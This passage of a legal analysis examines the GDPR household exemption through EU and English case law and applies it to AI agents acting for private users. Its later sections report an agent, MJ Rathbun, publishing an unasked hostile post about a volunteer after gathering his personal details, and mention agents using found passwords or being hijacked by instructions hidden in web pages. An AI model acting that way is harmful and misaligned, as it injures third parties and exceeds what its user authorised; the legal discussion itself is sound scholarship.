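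Suppose Marta writes to three friends about Jonas's illness, and one of them posts her message on a public page. Marta should keep the exemption because her message is ordinary correspondence. The friend should lose it for the post, having made the message available to an indefinite audience. The Gelderland judge's remark about photographs being passed on could support a stricter view, but the judge had other reasons for the decision. Marta might also lose the exemption if she had sent the message to someone because she wanted them to publish it.

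A limited audience is necessary for the exemption but does not guarantee it. A private person can also lose the exemption because of a professional purpose, or because of where they collect the data, as in the Ryneš case about a home security camera.

The audience test may not have survived the GDPR. A leaked draft of the regulation contained the test, but the Commission's first official proposal did not. Members of the European Parliament tried several times to restore it and failed. Van de Sloot concludes from this that the GDPR arguably overrules the Court of Justice on this point.

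That argument infers a lot from an omission. The article's wording did not change, and legislators who wanted to reverse a well-known judgment could have said so. The Dutch court considered the likely audience under the GDPR, and the English court applied Lindqvist to the UK's version. But the Court of Justice decided Lindqvist, Satamedia and Buivids under the old directive, so a private publisher could still raise the argument.

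### Duties outside the exemption

Someone who publishes outside the exemption needs a legal ground. Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, explains in *Social Media* that this applies to anyone who uses an open profile to post a video or information identifying a person, and gives consent as an example of a legal ground. Without one, the post breaks the law and the person in it can ask for it to be deleted.

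A controller without consent can also rely on a legitimate interest, unless the interests or rights of the person concerned outweigh it. A photograph of a village fair with some recognisable faces in the background might well pass that test. Information about health is harder to justify, because the law generally prohibits its use unless a specific exception applies, such as explicit consent. The Court of Justice held in Lindqvist that even a foot injury counts as health data, so news of a friend's cancer treatment does too.

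The publisher must also inform the people concerned, which is the duty that the Latvian agency thought Buivids had broken.

These are heavy duties for someone running a hobby page, and the Court of Justice acknowledged in Lindqvist that they were "many and significant". It told national courts to weigh Mrs Lindqvist's freedom of expression and religious activity against her colleagues' privacy. They also had to keep any penalty proportionate, considering how long the breach lasted and how much the information mattered to the people concerned. A volunteer who removes a page after the first complaint should therefore fare much better than someone who leaves it online for years.

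### The journalism defence

A private person who publishes to the world may be able to rely on the special rules for journalism. The GDPR requires member states to relax many of its duties for journalistic, academic, artistic and literary work where this is necessary to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression. The publisher is still subject to the GDPR, unlike under the household exemption, but has fewer duties. In Lindqvist, the Commission suggested that Mrs Lindqvist's parish pages were an artistic and literary creation.

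In Buivids, the Court of Justice held that an amateur can use the journalism rules. Journalism means disclosing information, opinions or ideas to the public, whatever the medium. Posting his video of police officers on YouTube did not prevent Buivids from using these rules, and he did not have to prove that the police had misbehaved.

The Court also limited the journalism defence to cases where the sole purpose of the recording and its publication was to inform the public, and said that not everything on the internet that contains personal data is journalism. Even where the defence applies, it removes duties only as far as strictly necessary. A national court has to consider, among other things, whether the publication contributes to a debate of public interest, how well known the person affected is, how the publisher obtained the information and whether it is true. The Court left the outcome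 for Buivids to the Latvian judges.

The Court of Justice narrowed the defence in *ND v Legal Newsdesk Sweden AB* (2026), decided on 9 July. The company ran Lexbase, a database where anyone could pay to look up people involved in Swedish criminal proceedings. It published a 2011 judgment convicting a man the Court calls ND. He asked the company to erase his data, but it did not do so immediately, and the judgment stayed accessible until February 2024. He sued for 300,000 kronor, about €26,000.

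Legal Newsdesk had a certificate that gave the database constitutional protection under Swedish freedom of expression law. According to the Swedish court, the GDPR therefore did not apply, and people in the database could only bring defamation proceedings. Such proceedings would have been little use to ND, because his conviction was real.

The Court of Justice held that selling access to court documents is not in itself journalism. For it to count as journalism, the publisher must edit or adapt the material, or at least choose it according to an editorial policy. The publisher must also verify factual claims and follow the profession's ethical rules. The Court left the final decision to the Swedish judges but indicated that Lexbase probably did not meet these conditions.

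It is unclear whether someone like Buivids could now rely on the journalism defence. He chose what to film and had a point to make, which might count as an editorial decision. But he uploaded only one video, and it is unclear how he would follow a professional code of conduct. Amateur journalism probably still qualifies, because the Court did not limit the defence to professionals and was dealing with a commercial database. People who post raw documents or recordings without checking them are in a much weaker position. The verification requirement alone would be a problem for a post like the one about Shambaugh, which mixed invented details with real ones.

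The Court added that member states may not create similar exemptions for other kinds of expression, so an ordinary post gets no special treatment unless it is journalistic, academic, artistic or literary. Member states also may not leave people with only defamation law by taking away their right under the GDPR to complain to a regulator, go to court or claim compensation.

### Strict regulators, little enforcement

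Data protection authorities mostly take a strict view of individuals who publish online. For *Beyond ‘having a domestic’?*, written before the GDPR took effect, David Erdos surveyed authorities across the European Economic Area and reviewed their websites. Almost all the authorities thought data protection law applied to individuals' online publishing. About half thought posting about someone on a social network generally required that person's consent, and many were reluctant to apply the journalism rules even to individuals addressing the public at large.

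The authorities have rarely pursued private people. According to van de Sloot, the Commission's 2012 impact assessment for the GDPR found that member states often limited or ignored the duties of social network users and concentrated on the networks instead. The Article 29 Working Party also said that regulators had focused almost entirely on companies and professionals. Someone who writes about their colleagues online is therefore unlikely to be prosecuted as Lindqvist was.

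The Working Party did not want the audience to decide every case. In 2013, it proposed that regulators also consider the following:

- whether the person publishing had a personal or household relationship with the people described
- whether the scale and frequency of the activity suggested professional or full-time work
- whether several people were acting together in an organised way
- whether the publication could harm someone, for instance by intruding on their privacy

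The Working Party gave the example of a person who works in a flower shop and blogs about their day, perhaps mentioning customers and colleagues. It did not accept that this person should lose the exemption simply because anyone could read the blog, as they would under Lindqvist. The proposal would let more harmless bloggers keep the exemption, but they would have to guess how a regulator might weigh five factors before they posted.

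Critics think the law reaches too far into everyday life. Techdirt called the Gelderland result ridiculous and feared that people would use the GDPR to censor one another. But an expert quoted in the BBC's *Grandmother ordered to delete Facebook photos under GDPR* said the ruling followed the European Court's position of many years. Van de Sloot points out that even someone selling a Dan Brown novel online makes the author's name available to an unlimited number of people.

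Advocate General Bobek took the criticism further with an example that the Leiden law professor Zwenne (2022) quoted to Dutch lawyers in *ontwikkelingen in privacywetgeving (AVG & UAVG)*. Bobek imagined sitting with four friends in a public place and making an unflattering remark about a neighbour, using information he had just received by email. He thought the exemption would probably not apply, and asked whether he would suddenly have all the heavy duties of a controller. Four friends are hardly an indefinite audience, so the difficulty comes from the public setting. The example still shows how easily ordinary gossip can fall under a law written for organisations.

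The audience test is also a poor guide to how much harm a publication does. Even a kind remark about a neighbour is outside the exemption if it is on a public page. If news of Jonas's cancer had gone only to a private group of 40 friends and colleagues, it could have hurt him just as much, but Marta would have had a good argument that she was exempt. However, people can apply the test before they post, by checking who will have access, without predicting how much damage the post might do.

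Erdos proposed replacing it with three groups. The exemption would cover individual publication unless it posed a serious risk to privacy or other fundamental data protection rights. People with a message for the general public would get the same protection as journalists. Other self-expression would be subject only to the core of data protection law, under the GDPR's general clause on freedom of expression.

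Legal Newsdesk Sweden makes this much harder to achieve through interpretation. The Court of Justice held that the general clause does not allow member states to create exemptions for expression outside the four listed categories, and it tied journalism to verification and professional ethics. Legislators could still adopt something like Erdos's scheme, but they would probably have to amend the GDPR.

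## When does a private purpose stop protecting the user?

A private person can lose the household exemption even if they publish nothing and their motive is entirely private. In 2014, the Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not cover a man who had filmed the street outside his house to protect his family. In 2018, it ruled the same way on preachers who took notes on the people they visited. In cases where private and business affairs overlapped, English judges exempted neighbours who managed their block of flats together, but not a landscape gardener who sent friends and relatives his recordings of a threatening client.

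### The camera under the eaves

František Ryneš installed a camera under the eaves of his home in October 2007, after unknown people had attacked him and his family for several years and repeatedly broken their windows. According to the judgment, reproduced in EU Law Radar's *Case C-212/13, Ryneš*, the camera could not turn, and it filmed the entrance to his house, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. It recorded without sound onto a hard disk, which overwrote old pictures when full. There was no monitor for live viewing, and only Ryneš had direct access to the recordings.

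Within two days, someone broke another window with a catapult. Ryneš gave the recording to the police, and it led to two suspects. One of them then asked the Czech data protection office whether the camera was lawful. The office found that Ryneš had filmed people in the street without telling them or getting their consent, and had not reported the system to the office. It fined him, according to the Court's press release, *The Data Protection Directive applies to a video recording* (2014).

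Ryneš challenged the decision in a Prague court and lost. The judges thought the exemption did not apply because he had collected the pictures to give to the police. He appealed to the Czech Supreme Administrative Court, which asked the Court of Justice for guidance. At the time, Austrian, Spanish and Belgian law covered cameras that filmed public places to prevent crime, while the UK's Information Commissioner treated cameras used to protect homes from burglars as exempt.

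The Czech court accepted that Ryneš had only wanted to protect his family and their property, but the Court of Justice still put him outside the exemption. It read the exemption narrowly because the fundamental right to privacy allows exceptions to data protection only where they are strictly necessary. The exemption also covers only "purely" personal or household activities, and the Court took this to mean that the processing must stay within the private setting of the person doing it. A camera that covers a public space, "even partially", is directed outwards from that setting.

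Ryneš wanted to protect his family from attack, which is about as private as a purpose can be. Since that was not enough, no private purpose can be enough by itself. It also made no difference that only he could view the recordings until he went to the police.

The Court said that correspondence and address books are purely personal even if they "incidentally" concern other people's private lives. Someone who writes to a relative about a friend's illness therefore does not lose the exemption merely because the letter concerns the friend's private life.

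### The Advocate General's test

Advocate General Jääskinen had reached the same result by somewhat different reasoning. According to Woods (2014), a law professor at the University of Essex, Jääskinen argued that objective factors should decide whether the exemption applies, not the views of the people involved. In his view, it covers activities closely connected to someone's private life that do not significantly affect the private lives of others. These need not happen at home, and he mentioned a hotel room and a family car as other places for family life.

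He accepted that filming for security could in principle be a household activity. But it was not exclusively one, because it affected people in the street who might want to stay anonymous. Whether anyone stored or used the pictures made no difference. He limited his opinion to fixed cameras that film constantly and did not want to discuss mobile phones.

The Advocate General's test depends on the effect on other people, while the Court's depends on where the camera points. His test matches the harm more closely, since a camera aimed at a neighbour's front door is worse than one that catches a strip of empty pavement. It is also harder to apply in advance, and taken literally it would leave many letter writers unprotected, because letters often affect other people's lives significantly. The Court avoided that problem by expressly protecting correspondence.

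### Should the location decide?

Woods criticised the judgment for giving little guidance on what the exemption covers. In her account, the Court essentially asserted that something that impinges on a public space cannot be purely private. She also noted that the Court did not rely on Lindqvist, its earlier judgment about publication to an indefinite audience.

Making location decisive can produce odd results. Suppose two neighbours install the same camera for the same reason. One films only her own garden and records every guest who walks through it, while the other films his front steps and a metre of pavement that hardly anyone uses. On the Court's reasoning, motive makes no difference, so he has the duties of a controller and she probably does not, even though she may be recording far more about identifiable people.

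Motive matters at the next stage, where a controller without consent can still rely on a legitimate interest. The Court named the protection of Ryneš's property, health and family as one such interest. It added that he might not have to inform people if doing so was impossible or took disproportionate effort, and that member states could restrict some duties to prevent crime or protect the rights of others. Recent ECL (2014), a blog on European contract law, noted that the national court would have to balance the interests of both sides.

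Woods thinks that weighing interests in this way probably lets courts draw finer distinctions than an all-or-nothing exemption, which decides only whether the law applies. A court can treat someone who walks past for a few seconds differently from someone visiting the house opposite. It can let a parent film their children in a park but object if the parent later puts the film on an open website.

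The reply is a good one on whether the filming is lawful, but it does not remove the burden on the homeowner. He has to judge in advance whether a court would side with him, and Woods notes that member states did not apply the legitimate interest test consistently. Even if he is right, he still has a controller's other duties. A homeowner with a good reason to film is therefore in a much weaker position than one who is exempt.

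### Notes taken on the doorstep

A camera pointing at a street clearly reaches into public space. The Court of Justice considered a less obvious case involving notes that Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland took while preaching from door to door. They wrote down strangers' names and addresses, and sometimes their religious beliefs and family circumstances, to remember them on a later visit. The people they visited neither knew about the notes nor agreed to them.

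In September 2013, the Finnish Data Protection Board prohibited the religious community from collecting such data unless it followed data protection law. A Helsinki court annulled the decision because it did not regard the community as a controller. The Finnish Supreme Administrative Court then referred the case, usually called Jehovan todistajat after the community's Finnish name.

In its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2018), the Court held that the exemption did not cover the notes. It said "personal or household" refers to the activity of the person who processes the data, not the person the data are about, so notes on a stranger's family are not a household matter for the preacher. Preaching also extends beyond the preacher's private sphere because it is meant to reach people who do not share the preacher's faith. Freedom of religion protects door-to-door preaching, but the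 Court said this did not make it purely personal.

The Court's other reason is less convincing. Preachers passed some of the data to their congregations, which kept lists of people who did not want more visits. According to the Court, this made the data accessible to "a potentially unlimited number of persons". But an internal list is far less accessible than an open web page, and the Court did not explain how outsiders would see it. The ruling stands without this argument because the preaching was directed outwards anyway.

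Data protection law covers handwritten notes such as the preachers' only if they belong to a structured filing system. The Court said that notes qualify if people can easily find a particular person in them, even without index cards or formal lists. This requirement rarely matters for software, because the law covers automated processing even without a filing system.

The second holding concerned the community itself. The community said that it did not require anyone to take notes and did not know what they contained or which preachers had written them. But it and its congregations drew up maps to divide areas among the preachers, and kept records of the preachers and the publications they handed out. The community had printed guidelines on note-taking in at least one of its magazines. It had also supplied forms for the notes, but stopped after the data protection supervisor recommended doing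 so.

The Court held that a community which organises, coordinates and encourages preaching in this way can be a joint controller with its members. According to its press release, *A religious community, such as the Jehovah's Witnesses, is a controller* (2018), the community need not have access to the data or have given written instructions. The Court reasoned that the notes served the community's own aim of spreading its faith, and that the community influenced the processing for that aim. It left the Finnish judges to check the facts.

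The preachers were still controllers even though the community was one too. An organisation therefore cannot avoid responsibility by leaving the files with its volunteers, and the volunteers cannot rely on the exemption just because they act out of personal conviction. The point about access may also matter for companies that supply AI agents without seeing the data on a user's machine.

### Neighbours who run a building

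The English Court of Appeal took a more generous view of private life in Ittihadieh (2017). Mr Ittihadieh had fallen out with the company that managed his block of flats, whose directors were also his neighbours. He asked to see the data held about him and made clear that he intended to sue the company, its directors and its secretary for discrimination, harassment and personal injury. The company gave him some 400 documents, but he wanted more, according to Panopticon's *Yet another subject access judgment…* (2017). Panopticon is the blog of 11KBW, a barristers' chambers whose members appeared in the case.

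The first judge decided that Ittihadieh had addressed his request only to the company. The judge added that the directors would most likely have been exempt anyway, as reported in Panopticon's *Section 7(9) Again (What, Again?)* (2015). On appeal, Ittihadieh argued that the exemption covered only matters within a person's own household.

The Court of Appeal disagreed. It held that the exemption covered data the directors kept in a personal capacity about managing the building they lived in, including data about a neighbour. It also thought that someone who emails a friend to ask for a good plumber would be exempt. A narrower reading might have made millions of people criminals for failing to register as controllers. The GDPR has since abolished the general duty to register, so that concern is weaker now.

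The more lasting argument, which Lord Justice Lewison pointed out, is that making someone hand over data about their household affairs intrudes on their privacy too. Courts therefore have to balance the privacy of the person asking against that of the person holding the data. Lewison did not try to draw an exact line, but he thought managing the block directly concerned the directors' private lives and households.

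This goes a little further than Ryneš. Lewison relied on the Court of Justice's remark that letters remain exempt even if they incidentally concern other people, but a message about a dispute with a neighbour concerns that neighbour directly. The wording of the British law may have made a generous reading easier, because the *Data Protection Act 1998* exempted data that an individual processed "only for the purposes of" personal, family or household affairs, including recreation, while the directive and the GDPR refer to an activity. English judges still use Ittihadieh to interpret the UK GDPR, but it does not bind courts in the EU.

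### The gardener's recordings

The exemption failed in Harrison v Cameron, another English case, although Alasdair Cameron, who relied on it, had feared for his family. Cameron owned a landscape gardening company and was working on the garden of Mark Harrison, the head of a property investment firm. On 7 May 2022, Harrison ended the contract in an angry phone call. Cameron called him back and secretly recorded two conversations on a phone that his children used for games. Harrison threatened to send "two of my friends from Manchester" and said he was coming to Cameron's home to "administer an education".

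Over the next 12 days, Cameron sent the recordings to five people who worked for his company, two relatives and five friends. One of the relatives forwarded them to another friend, who shared them with a brother, and Cameron's wife sent transcripts to a third relative. That brought the number of recipients in dispute to 15. Copies also reached people in the property industry, though nobody showed in court how they got there. Harrison believed the leak had cost him more than £10 million by spoiling the purchase of a shopping centre in Chester. He demanded the names of everyone who had received the recordings.

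In *Mark Harrison v Alasdair Cameron & Anor*, Mrs Justice Steyn (2024) identified the people Cameron sent the recording to as employees, relatives and friends. Both sides agreed that the exemption did not cover the copies he sent to employees, so the dispute was about those he sent to relatives and friends. This makes the ruling stricter than 5 Essex Chambers later suggested when it described the case as being about sharing a recording with business contacts.

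Cameron's lawyer argued that his client was seeking support, protection and advice from people close to him. The GDPR's recital excludes activities with any connection to work from the exemption for personal activities, but the lawyer said the judge should not treat this as a separate requirement. Otherwise, he argued, someone who messages their spouse about an upsetting day in the office would have to comply with data protection law.

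Steyn found that Cameron was not engaged in a purely personal activity when he passed on the recordings. She accepted that people must be able to chat about their work with friends and family, and she believed that Cameron had been frightened. But he had recorded a business call as a director of his company, at least partly for business reasons, and the recordings were part of the data that the company held about a client. When he passed them on, he was sharing that data and seeking advice about the end of the contract. His messages fit this finding, as he told one friend he was worried that a leak would "ruin our tactics".

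Much depends on how one describes the activity. Cameron was both warning his relatives about a man who had threatened the family and sending out a recording of a client, and only the first description sounds purely personal. Steyn did not hold that every link with work rules out a purely personal purpose, but she gave decisive weight to the business side of what he did. This is hard on someone in Cameron's position, but it follows from the word "purely", and he is still free to tell his friends in his own words what had happened.

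Steyn rejected Cameron's argument about the exemption but dismissed the claim against him personally. She found that he had made and shared the recordings as a director, so only his company was a controller. A director who loses the exemption is not automatically protected in this way, because, as she noted, a rogue director who acts without authority may become a controller himself.

The company did not have to name the recipients either. Steyn agreed with the Court of Justice that people are normally entitled to the names of those who received their data, not just categories such as "friends". But a controller may withhold names to protect the rights of others. Harrison had made serious threats, and his solicitors had sent demanding letters to about two dozen employees, so the company could reasonably fear that he would pursue the recipients.

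Cameron was protected because a company was the controller instead of him. If a private person without a company loses the exemption, there is normally nobody else who can be the controller.

### Three questions to ask

The four cases suggest three questions about a private person's use of data: whose purpose does it serve, does it reach into other people's space, and does it have a commercial or organisational side? The table shows how they apply to each case.

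| Case | Whose purpose? | Reach into other people's space? | Commercial or organisational side? | Exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryneš | His own and his family's | Yes, the street and the house opposite | No | No |
| Jehovan todistajat | The preachers' and the community's | Yes, visits to strangers | Yes, the community organised the preaching | No |
| Ittihadieh | The directors' own, as residents | Only into shared life in the building | Yes, a management company, but the directors also acted as neighbours | Yes |
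| Harrison v Cameron | Cameron's and his company's | The judge did not rely on this | Yes, a recorded business call | No |

A user needs at least a private purpose to be protected. Marta has one if she asks her guests about allergies so that she can cook for her own party. If she collects the same answers for her sports club's annual dinner, the purpose is at least partly the club's, and the club may be a controller even if it never sees her list.

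Purposes can also change after someone has collected the data. According to Woods, the UK regulator once advised that a person who used a wearable camera for their own purposes would probably be exempt, but would lose the exemption if they used the footage for a local campaign or a new business. Information Rights and Wrongs agrees with guidance from the Family Justice Council, an advisory body in England and Wales, that covert recordings made for use in court will not normally be exempt. Even in a dispute as personal as one over a child, a recording made as evidence is intended for people outside the family.

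"Other people's space" must cover more than streets and squares. In Jehovan todistajat, the Court of Justice based its reasoning on the preaching as a whole, rather than on whether a doorstep is public, and found that the preaching was directed at people outside the preachers' private lives. Preparing to approach strangers therefore raises the same difficulty as filming them, but keeping friends' phone numbers does not, even though those friends are also outside the household.

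Deciding whether a purpose is commercial or organisational takes the most judgment, because private life includes clubs, jobs and shared buildings. Mentioning work in a message cannot be enough to end the protection, since Steyn protected ordinary conversation about work. Cameron's position was weaker because he used material from his business and sought advice about a business dispute. A nurse who tells her partner about a terrible shift is in a much better position than one who forwards a recording of a patient.

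Belonging to an organisation does not rule out the exemption either. In the Greenwich Yacht Club case, the member who had posted about mooring fees relied on Ittihadieh and argued that his situation differed from Cameron's. The judge accepted that his posts in the club's closed groups were exempt, although they were entirely about club business. The member was pursuing his own quarrel, whereas the preachers in Finland were carrying out their community's mission.

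## On which side of the line do an agent's actions fall?

A private person can probably let an agent read their mail without losing the household exemption, but would almost certainly lose it if the agent published an accusation on an open website. The answers for actions between these two are mostly inference, because the courts have ruled on web pages, cameras, doorstep notes and phone recordings rather than on AI agents. The Court of Justice has said much more about what the exemption excludes than about what it covers. *On the Principle of Accountability* (2020), a paper about smart homes, reports that the court had never ruled in favour of anyone who relied on the exemption. The paper suggests that the court is strict because an exemption may leave the people affected with no protection.

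The table applies the criteria from the case law to five things an agent might do for a user with private motives. The closed group appears twice because its size may change the answer.

| What the agent does | Who can see the result? | Purpose and reach | Exempt? | What the case law settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises an inbox | Only the user | Private; friends' lives come up incidentally | Very probably | Correspondence is exempt; applying this to an agent is inference |
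| Compiles a file on a neighbour from the open web | Only the user | Private, but aimed at someone outside the household | Unclear; a single search is safer than constant watching | Nothing directly |
| Records bystanders through glasses or a phone | Only the user | Private, but covers public space | Probably not, if it records continuously | Fixed cameras that film the street are outside; wearable ones are inference |
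| Posts to a closed group of 12 | Twelve friends | Private | Very probably | An English ruling exempts posts in members-only groups |
| Posts to a closed group of 4,000 | Members, mostly strangers | Hard to describe as private life | Doubtful | Nothing directly |
| Publishes an accusation on a public site, unasked | Anyone | A private motive makes no difference | No | The audience rule is settled; the user's responsibility for the act is inference |

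### Summarising an inbox

Every morning, Marta's agent summarizes her new messages for her. Today's summary mentions that one friend's marriage is in trouble and that Jonas starts chemotherapy on Monday. Only Marta sees it. The Court of Justice said in the Ryneš case that correspondence remains purely personal even if it incidentally concerns other people's private lives.

It is fairly safe to infer that the exemption also covers software that reads the correspondence for her. Legislators wrote it for people with computers. An ordinary spam filter already processes every message, so the exemption would cover almost nothing if automation alone ended it.

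Marta's exemption is less secure if her mailbox also contains work. Van de Sloot mentions the Google Spain case, in which an advocate general suggested that data protection law applies even to reading a newspaper on a tablet, unless the reader does it for personal reasons. An accountant who reads the financial news at home for work would then have to comply in full. On that view, an agent's handling of Jonas's message could be exempt while its handling of the next message, from a client, is not. Courts do divide one person's activities like this, as the English judge did with the yacht club member's group posts and his website.

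Another weakness is that the Court never explained what it meant by "incidentally", as van de Sloot notes. Jonas's illness comes up incidentally when Marta asks what's new, but not when she asks for everything he has ever written about his health. She would probably still be exempt in the second case, because rereading a friend's letters is private, but what the Court said about correspondence would support her less directly.

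### Compiling a file on a neighbour

Now Marta falls out with a neighbour over a fence and asks the agent to find out what it can about him. It saves planning applications, old newspaper articles and social media posts in a file and adds a guess at his income, but she doesn't show the file to anyone.

The neighbour could point to Ryneš, where the Court refused the exemption because the camera was directed outwards from the home. Marta could answer that searching the web is different from filming. The Article 29 Working Party left open the possibility that people who harvest open databases for personal activities are exempt. Van de Sloot finds this hard to reconcile with the Court's approach to data from public places, but he also thinks that approach produces strange results. Someone who happens to film a neighbour walking past isn't exempt, while someone who emails a friend a detailed description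 of the neighbour limping home after an operation seems to be.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission offers Marta some support, since its short explanation of the exemption sets no condition about where the data came from.

How far the agent goes probably matters most. Looking someone up before a difficult conversation is ordinary behaviour, and it would be odd if searching for a name online made a person a controller. An agent that checks the neighbour's accounts every night and adds to a file on him is much more like a camera aimed at his front door. What the data is about also matters. The English Court of Appeal exempted directors who held data about a neighbour because the data concerned the building they all lived in, so a file about the fence is more likely to be exempt than one about the neighbour's love life.

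Agents can also produce information that nobody published. In *Data protection and privacy risks*, the UK's ICO warned in January 2026 that agentic systems can quickly infer new personal information, including sensitive details that the original task did not obviously require. If Marta is exempt, the neighbour has no right under the GDPR to see these guesses or have them corrected. The EDPB (2026) adopted guidelines on web scraping in July, but they deal with organisations that collect data to train generative AI, so they don't help him either.

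### Recording bystanders

Suppose Marta wears camera glasses, and her agent keeps a searchable record of her day so that she can ask where she left her keys. A fixed home camera that films even part of the street is outside the exemption, however good the owner's reasons. The same may be true of a camera that moves with its owner, like Marta's glasses, but that is an inference.

Continuous recording is more like Ryneš's camera than a holiday photo, because it captures everyone who passes. It is worse in one respect, since people on Ryneš's street could learn where the camera was. Marta is therefore probably outside the exemption, though a court might decide differently if she only asked the agent to read a street sign while a stranger was in the picture. A blind user who needs a constant description of the street would probably also fall outside the exemption, but would have a very strong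 legitimate interest in the processing.

The answer is less clear on private property. According to van de Sloot, the Working Party thought that a camera at an entrance shared by several homes was not exempt, but that a car's system could be if it processed no data about third parties. The advocate general in Ryneš thought that systematic recording to identify people could not be purely personal, even indoors, but might still be a household activity.

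Gültekin Várkonyi (2021), in *Applicability of the GDPR on Personal Household Robots*, goes further and treats a home as partly public once other people enter it. That reads Ryneš too broadly, because a dinner guest is not in a public street and having friends over is a normal part of household life. Secretly recording them may well break other laws, though.

### Posting to a closed group

Marta asks the agent to tell people that the party has moved to June, and the agent adds that the reason is Jonas's treatment. If it posts this to a group of 12 friends, she should be exempt. According to Information Rights and Wrongs, the judge in the yacht club case accepted the argument that posting in such groups is "quintessentially personal". The ruling is English, but it fits the Court of Justice's reasoning in Buivids, which depended on access being unrestricted.

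If the agent posts the same text to a closed group of 4,000 local parents, Marta's position is much weaker. Van de Sloot imagines a party where an electronic board shows the marital status of all 500 guests, with their consent. He asks whether data protection law would apply, and whether it would matter if anyone could walk in. A closed group, like an invitation-only party, has a definite audience. But the Court also requires the activity to belong to private or family life, and a message to thousands of strangers hardly does. The yacht club ruling doesn't go that far. It concerned a members' forum that 5 Essex Chambers describes as reaching hundreds of people, and they belonged to the same club.

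If Marta belongs to both groups and told the agent only to "let people know", she may never have chosen between them, and whether she has the duties of a controller could depend on which group the agent picked.

### Publishing an accusation unasked

Nobody knows where the operator of MJ Rathbun lives, so any analysis of the attack on Scott Shambaugh under EU law is hypothetical. If the operator lived in the EU, the exemption would not cover the post, because anyone could read the blog. Under Lindqvist, it makes no difference that the project was a hobby. The exemption probably would not cover the agent's search for personal details about Shambaugh either, because the search supplied material for a publication. If the agent had published nothing, the search would be more like the file on the neighbour.

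But an operator who loses the exemption is a controller only if they also determined the purposes and means of the processing. The operator here says they neither ordered the post nor read it.

### Did the user "determine" the act?

The agent cannot be the controller, but it may shape the processing in practice, for instance by choosing methods and the order of tasks, as the law professor Ana Beduschi points out in the University of Exeter's *Agentic AI tests the limits of data protection law, study finds*.

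There is a good case that the user still decides enough. The AEPD treats an agent's autonomy as a design choice the controller makes, with options ranging from an agent that only proposes actions to one that acts while a human watches. The ICO similarly points out that people who deploy agents can't fully control how the agents behave, but do decide whether to deploy them and how much risk to accept. MJ Rathbun's operator made both decisions when they gave the agent a public blog and told it to respond without asking.

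The Court of Justice hasn't required detailed control either. It held that the Jehovah's Witnesses community could be a joint controller without seeing its preachers' notes or giving them written instructions. Gültekin Várkonyi cites Wirtschaftsakademie, in which the Court held that a German educational body with a Facebook fan page was a joint controller of the visitor data Facebook collected, because Facebook could not have collected it if the body hadn't created the page. By the same reasoning, the operator made the attack on Shambaugh possible.

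However, both organisations wanted roughly the kind of processing that took place. The religious community, for example, wanted its preachers to remember whom they had visited. The operator, if their account is true, wanted bug fixes and progress reports, not a hostile portrait of a volunteer. They made the portrait possible, but it is not obvious that they thereby determined its purpose.

Steyn quoted an earlier ruling that a controller is responsible for people who process data on its behalf, and noted that a rogue employee may become a controller instead. A human assistant who goes rogue could therefore take over the responsibility, but software can't. Responsibility for a rogue AI agent either stays with the user, passes to a company behind the agent, or disappears. That is a practical reason to leave it with the user, but a court would still have to find that the user meets the definition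 of a controller.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that treating the agent as the controller's instrument settles who is liable for the processing, but not whether anyone authorised the action, or whether it was proportionate or reversible.

The closer an agent's act is to its assigned task, the harder it should be for the user to disown the act. Marta told her agent to post news without specifying the audience, so she is responsible if it picks the larger group. MJ Rathbun's operator told the agent to blog about its work and deal with comments. The attack was a blog post about the agent's work, so a court could reasonably find that the operator had determined enough of the act to be responsible for it, even if they never imagined such a post.

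An agent that finds a password and uses it to enter an account the user never connected has gone well beyond its task. If a stranger takes over the agent with instructions hidden in a web page, the stranger determines the purpose, though a user outside the exemption might still be at fault for failing to keep the data secure.

### Does it help if the user meant to stay private?

Marta might accept that the agent acted for her but argue that she had only wanted to tell her friends. The wording of the Jehovah's Witnesses ruling gives this argument some support, because the Court denied the exemption to activities whose "purpose is to make the data collected accessible" to an unrestricted number of people, and Marta had no such purpose. In Lindqvist, however, the Court looked at who could actually read the pages.

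Van de Sloot reports that the advocate general in Ryneš rejected this kind of argument because outsiders cannot verify a person's subjective purpose, and that purpose is irrelevant to the people affected. That reasoning also seems right for agents. Jonas's colleagues can read about his cancer whether Marta intended it or not, so a public post probably takes her outside the exemption even if the post surprises her.

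The user's intentions matter more for any penalty, and a user who deletes the post within the hour should have little to fear. Once she knows about the post, leaving it online is her own decision, and she can no longer say that only the agent chose the audience. MJ Rathbun's operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack, which would make it hard to disown anything the agent published in that time.

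### Does sending data to a cloud model count as disclosure?

Most agents send the messages they read to a model on a company's servers. If Marta's agent does this, she has in effect told a company about Jonas's illness, but she probably keeps the exemption. Under Recital 18, the GDPR still applies to the providers of such services when their users are exempt, which would make little sense if using a provider ended the exemption. Sending the messages to one company also doesn't expose them to an indefinite audience, and webmail has worked this way for decades.

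The AEPD takes the compatible view that an outside service that receives personal data during an organisation's task normally acts as the organisation's processor. The organisation then has to tell people about this extra recipient, which an exempt user does not. Van de Sloot points out that a processor is supposed to follow the controller's instructions and report leaks, but that its status is unclear when the only possible controller is exempt.

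Morel, Iwaya and Fischer-Hübner (2025) are a little more cautious in *SoK*, their review of AI assistants that help people make privacy choices. They say the exemption can apply when someone uses an assistant for private purposes on their own devices or on "servers under their control". They don't say whether it applies on anyone else's servers.

The cloud does create a risk for Jonas. The Future of Privacy Forum lists exposure of data to unauthorised third parties among the dangers of cloud-based agents. But if the company leaks his message, Marta has not published it in any ordinary sense.

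When an agent sends data to another agent, the result depends on whom the second agent acts for. Two friends' agents that arrange a date for dinner are carrying on correspondence. If Marta's agent tells a restaurant's booking agent what Jonas cannot eat during chemotherapy, it gives health data to a business. Van de Sloot asks whether a smart fridge's order for milk is a household activity or a partly commercial one. Buying milk is surely a household activity for the buyer, whatever it is for the shop, and booking a table for friends should be treated the same way. An agent that discusses Jonas on a network where anyone can read the posts has published information about him.

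Users may struggle to show which of these things happened. The ICO expects that information will be harder to trace when agents communicate with each other out of human sight. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists how to identify a controller among several agents and services as an open practical question. In the Dutch case about the grandchildren's photographs, the judge counted uncertainty about the privacy settings against the grandmother, and a user without logs could face the same problem.

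### When does memory become record-keeping?

An agent's long-term memory doesn't end the exemption merely because it lasts, since the diaries and address files that the drafters first had in mind last too. Much of that memory resembles a diary, although the user didn't write it. A diary often describes the lives of friends and relatives, as van de Sloot notes, and may contain very sensitive facts.

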